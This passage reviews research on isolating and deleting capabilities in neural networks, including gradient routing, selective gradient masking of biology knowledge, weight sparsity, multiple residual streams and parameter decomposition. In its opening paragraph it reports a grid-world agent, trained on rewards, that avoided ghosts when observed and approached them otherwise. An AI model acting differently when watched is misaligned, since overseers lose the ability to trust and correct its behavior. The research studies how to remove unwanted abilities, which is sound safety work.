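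The researchers also tried separating two behaviors instead of two topics. An agent in a small grid world could walk to a diamond, which they wanted, or to a ghost, which they did not. They could see which one it reached only in some episodes. In those episodes, they trained one of two subnetworks, depending on where the agent had gone, and in the rest they trained the whole agent. When they then used only the diamond subnetwork, the agent sought diamonds even where they could not see which target it reached. With labels at 5% of the target squares, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. An agent trained simply on rewards learned to avoid ghosts when observed and to approach them otherwise.

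### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a less disruptive version, called selective gradient masking, developed at Anthropic and its fellows program. The method sets aside 64 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in every layer for the unwanted topic. It treats three kinds of text differently.

| Text | What processes it | What it changes |
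|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the unwanted topic | The whole model | Only the set-aside part |
| Labeled as other topics | The model without the set-aside part | Everything else |
| Unlabeled | The whole model | The whole model |

After training, the researchers zero out the set-aside weights. The second row matters for editing because the rest of the model has already been trained to work without that part, whereas ordinary training doesn't prepare later components for this.

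The largest test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. An automatic classifier supplied the labels, so they contained natural mistakes, and articles on other topics could also contain some biology. The researchers compared masking against two filters. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict one also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

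They expressed lost ability as a compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 5% less training compute. They also fine-tuned each model on half biology text and half other text, and counted the steps until it was as good at biology as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Penalty, general knowledge | Penalty, neighboring sciences | Steps to relearn biology |
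|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 325 |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 350 |

The filters have negative penalties because those models used the freed compute to train on other topics. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and preserved much more of the neighboring sciences than the strict filter. The removal also lasted far longer than with a standard method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal states on the unwanted topic, where the model relearned biology in 50 steps.

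Some of this resistance may arise because the masked model is weaker overall and learns more slowly. To check, Shilov and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning on filtered models whose training had stopped early, at the same general loss as the masked model. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model relearned biology at about the same rate as the weakly filtered one. That is still a good result for a deletion, since the filtered model had never seen the labeled biology articles.

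One training run could in principle produce two models, a knowledgeable one before the deletion and a restricted one after it. But with the strictest masking, the model learned biology inefficiently, with an 85% penalty on the topic even before the deletion. Looser masking reduced this problem and still allowed strong removal.

### Why unlabeled text can follow labeled text

Routing can also act on text that the labels miss, which is its advantage over filtering out the labeled text, though filtering seems simpler if the labels are good enough for routing. Cloud and colleagues propose a mechanism for this called absorption, in which training on labeled text first builds useful features in the chosen region of the network. Those features then help predict related unlabeled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

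Suppose the correct output on biology text is 10. The main part of the model contributes 2 from its general knowledge of English, and labeled text has trained the set-aside part to contribute 8. An unlabeled biology article then produces no error, so the main part learns nothing from it. If the set-aside part contributed only 6, the error would be 2, and both parts would learn from the article. With filtering, there is no set-aside part, so the same article would push the main part from 2 toward 10.

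A similar effect let one member dominate the jointly trained DenseNets, but here it helps because the researchers choose which part dominates. A comparison method that gives each kind of text its own subnetwork supports the explanation. Only one subnetwork runs on each text, so the forest subnetwork could not help with unlabeled forest stories, and deleting it removed nothing unless every story had a label.

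Shilov and colleagues measured the leak in models trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted topic. In a model with 64 million parameters, they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the deletion, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% had leaked. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and it fell steadily as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

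The gradients partly confirm the mechanism. Without any masking, Spanish text changed the set-aside weights much more, relative to their size, than English text did. But the two languages changed the remaining weights by similar amounts, so gradient size cannot fully explain the low leakage. The researchers suspect that the gradients' direction matters too. Spanish is also an easy case because it has many tokens that English lacks.

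### Forcing most weights to zero

A developer who doesn't know in advance what to remove could try to make every behavior compact. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained models on Python code and, after every training step, kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many dimensions.

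They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of neurons and channels that could solve the task with everything else frozen at its average value. On average, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Ablating only the circuit severely reduced performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

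In the quotation mark circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the string. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may serve other tasks, which editing these parts could disrupt. A circuit for counting nested brackets was less isolated, since its six main channels alone had 283 connections to the rest of the network.

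The bracket circuit did allow a prediction that had failed in many ordinary models. The circuit measures nesting by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models have individually interpretable roles, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

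Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making the weights sparser also makes the model less capable, although widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both capability and interpretability. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the best ordinary ones.

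They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside a small ordinary one, with learned maps between the two models' internal states. When they changed the quotation type in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other quotation mark. A similar change to whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. In both cases they changed internal states only temporarily, so they did not test a lasting edit.

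### Several residual streams instead of one

Another way to encourage separation might be to give the model more than one residual stream. In an architecture called hyper-connections, each layer reads a weighted mixture of several streams and writes its output back to all of them with different weights. The streams also mix between layers. A more stable version requires the matrix of these mixing weights to have nonnegative entries, with every row and column adding up to 1.

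Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a model of the stable kind with 781 million parameters, 36 layers and four streams. One layer at a time, they set two streams to zero and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. They then restored one of the two streams and measured the divergence again. For example, a fall from 2.0 to 0.5 would count as 75% recovery. The table shows these percentages averaged over layers.

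| Streams set to zero | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4 | 58.7 |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6 | 74.8 |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1 | 66.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5 | 81.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6 | 82.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8 | 71.5 |

The extra streams brought more redundancy than separation. The two recoveries in each row sum to between 138% and 155%, whereas they would sum to 100% if the two streams did unrelated jobs and their damage added up. Peng, Rai and colleagues single out streams 0 and 2 as redundant, because each could replace much of what the other did. Streams 1 and 3 had similar contents, but stream 3 was considerably more useful. The researchers found no pair in which the model needed both streams.

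A stream that matters only for a rare behavior could be missed in these averages. The model had trained on only about 3.2 billion tokens and passed a knowledge check on 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so better-trained models might distribute functions across streams differently. However, *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) also found little balanced specialization. In its language models, the signal and the interpretable features were concentrated in one dominant stream. Initializing the streams differently reduced this dominance and improved performance.

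All the streams in these models learn from the same prediction error. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) instead trains different streams on different objectives.

### Looking for removable parts in a finished model

Parameter decomposition leaves the model's training alone and looks for separable parts in the weights it produced. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it at the interpretability company Goodfire to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as

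*W* = **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term is a subcomponent that detects one direction **v** in its input and writes one direction **u**, as the correction in a ROME edit does. Δ is a small remainder. Many subcomponents spanned several attention heads. The model used about 10,000 subcomponents in total and needed an average of 205 for any one token.

A second network scores every subcomponent from 0 to 1 at each token for how necessary it is to the model's output. Training keeps the scores low but requires the output to stay the same when the unneeded subcomponents are removed, wholly or partly and in any combination. Testing every combination would take far too long, so the method tries random ones and also searches for those that change the output most.

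Removing all the unneeded subcomponents at once would be a much weaker test. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a token's logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would seem unneeded, but removing only the first lowers it by 3. The stricter rule counts both as needed, so it detects the cancelling pairs that joint training permits.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Keeping only a suitable set of six subcomponents raises the probability to 90%. But when the researchers searched for a damaging combination of other subcomponents to leave in alongside those six, the probability fell below 0.05%. A set of 150 subcomponents, chosen to withstand such searches, still gave "her" 44%. A small circuit can therefore be sufficient for a behavior without helping much to predict what else an edit would disturb.

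The decomposition meets its requirement only approximately. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 when the search for damaging removals ran for 20 steps, and 40 when it ran for 320. Setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gave about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be an unreasonable requirement, since a search can exploit random noise that no realistic edit would trigger, but they think much better robustness is possible. Keeping only the needed subcomponents also raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after about a tenth of its training.

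Some deletions had fairly specific effects. On a prompt with an open angle bracket, removing two subcomponents from the full model lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 55% to 5%. Much of the lost probability moved to other closing marks.

The only lasting edit changed how the model completes emoticons. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but hardly to the same character elsewhere. They replaced its **u** with a vector pointing toward the letter "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked without training examples and had limited side effects. A LoRA trained on 947 examples achieved a better balance between the intended change and side effects. A LoRA trained on ten examples did better than the edit on text near emoticons but worse on text in general. The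 researchers call their example cherry-picked because they chose a task with a few dedicated subcomponents.

### Cost, prior knowledge and model size

| Approach | What one must know in advance | Main cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | The topic or behavior, with some labels | Damage to other abilities, partly repairable | 0.7 billion parameters |
| Selective gradient masking | The topic, with some labels | 5% of compute on general knowledge, 38% on neighboring topics | 254 million parameters |
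| Weight sparsity | Nothing before training, test tasks afterwards | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Several residual streams | Nothing | Not measured in the ablation study | 781 million parameters |
| Parameter decomposition | Nothing before training, examples of the behavior afterwards | A separate training run, and some lost accuracy if one keeps only the needed parts | 67 million parameters |

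The two routing methods have the best evidence of lasting removal, but a developer has to choose the target before training. Removing an unwanted behavior that appears after release would require a new training run. With sparsity and parameter decomposition, developers can look for the parts responsible for a behavior after training, but neither method has yet removed a behavior from a model in general use.

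Habits may also be harder to route than topics. If a developer routed insulting text to a set-aside part of the model and then deleted that part, the model might be unable to recognize an insult or explain why it is offensive. The grid-world agent comes closest to separating what a system does from what it knows, but it had only two behaviors, each with its own subnetwork. These language models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and Shilov and colleagues judged removal by prediction loss because theirs were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. They also expect that a user could restore some of the missing knowledge by putting it in the prompt.
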